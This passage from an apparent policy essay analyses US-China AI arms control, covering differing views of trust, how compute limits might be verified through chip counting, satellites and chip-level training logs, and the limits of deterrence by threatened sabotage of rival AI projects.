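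Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, does not expect much trust between China and the United States. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) observes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency gradually create trust, while Chinese diplomacy usually treats trust as a condition for cooperation. An American proposal for inspections could then fail because Washington would see them as a way to build trust, while Beijing would want trust first. Xiao recommends starting with less sensitive steps, such as sharing information about AI failures and keeping crisis channels open. China accepted some of these six months later, even though the United States still restricted its access to chips, so Beijing does not seem to need much trust for small steps.

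McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the present relationship allows, partly because China still hopes to catch up. This is plausible, and the lack of progress in November supports it. But a bigger American lead would not necessarily make a deal easier. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for nuclear control in 1946, when it had no bomb, and accepted limits on launchers in 1972, after it had caught up.

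China's nuclear policy also suggests that a country that is behind usually does not want to freeze the balance. The Shenzhen declaration promised a dialogue about nuclear risks, but Global Times called three-way arms negotiations with the United States and Russia unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller than theirs. Beijing might therefore become more willing to limit AI as it catches up, but Washington might become less willing, because an equal limit would remove the rest of its lead. The Soviets accepted a similar loss in 1987, when they agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans.

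### What a stronger agreement would have to check

Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, thought verification was good enough if it could reveal a militarily important breach in time to respond. A country needs years to build a large missile force, so its rival has time to notice. By contrast, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in less than two months. If one forbidden training run could produce a decisive advantage, inspectors would have to find it within weeks.

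Choosing what to measure would also be difficult. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise. Most proposals therefore limit the computing power used to build a model rather than its abilities.

Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. The main gap is existing chips. Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary enormously, and even a small error in the count could hide many clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3. China would also have to reveal how many chips Huawei makes, which it now has good reason to keep secret.

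Satellites could help find large unregistered data centres. A powerful AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a cluster of 100,000 needs roughly 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. Its power lines and cooling would be hard to hide. But a cluster like DeepSeek's needs only about three megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

Inspectors inside a registered data centre would then have to find out what its chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a record of the model it was working on, and the owner would keep a log of every large training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and check that their records matched the log.

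Inspectors would not need to check many chips. Suppose a country secretly used 1 per cent of its registered chips for a forbidden run, and every chip involved had a suspicious record. An inspector who checked one chip at random would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the run. With a random sample of 300, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300), however many chips the country had. But no sample would find chips the country had never registered, which is why the initial count is so important.

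Several technical problems remain:

- Both governments would have to trust the device that keeps the records. China would suspect an American chip of spying, and the United States would worry that Chinese engineers had altered it.
- Inspectors need enough information to recognise a forbidden run, but not so much that they could copy the model. They could rerun small parts of the training on a computer that both countries controlled, though somebody would first have to build one secure enough.
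- Developers increasingly train a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Much of that work looks like running a finished model for customers, so it is harder to recognise than older kinds of training.
- The computing power needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months for language models. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 12,500 in two years, and the limit would have to fall too.

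An agreement could be worthwhile despite these problems. The 1972 treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union also had gaps, but both governments thought they were better off with the treaties. An agreement that covered only the largest computing clusters could still slow the most expensive projects, and if today's two rivals fear a disaster enough, even fairly unreliable checks could make them hold back. But each would have to let the other's inspectors closer to its most valuable technology than either side did in 1972, and they have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

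### Restraint by threat

Governments could also try to hold each other back without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state that tried to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. If every government knew this, none would try to dominate. The authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war that would destroy both. They also want states to keep AI chips away from terrorists and to stay competitive.

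The threat does not require trust, so an offensive realist could accept it more easily than a treaty. But a government would have to know when its rival was getting close to superintelligence, which is at least as hard as checking compliance with a treaty, since the rival would not be cooperating. During the Cold War, neither side could mistake a nuclear attack for ordinary business, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

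Sabotage may also fail. The Stuxnet computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. An AI developer could keep copies of its model in several places and start again. It would probably hide its work better after the first attack, which would make further sabotage and any later agreement harder.

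The threat of attack is most believable when the attack is mild, because a cyberattack that delays a project by a month is unlikely to start a war. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start one, so a rival might not believe anyone would do it. Such threats could also make each government more anxious to finish first, before the other could attack.
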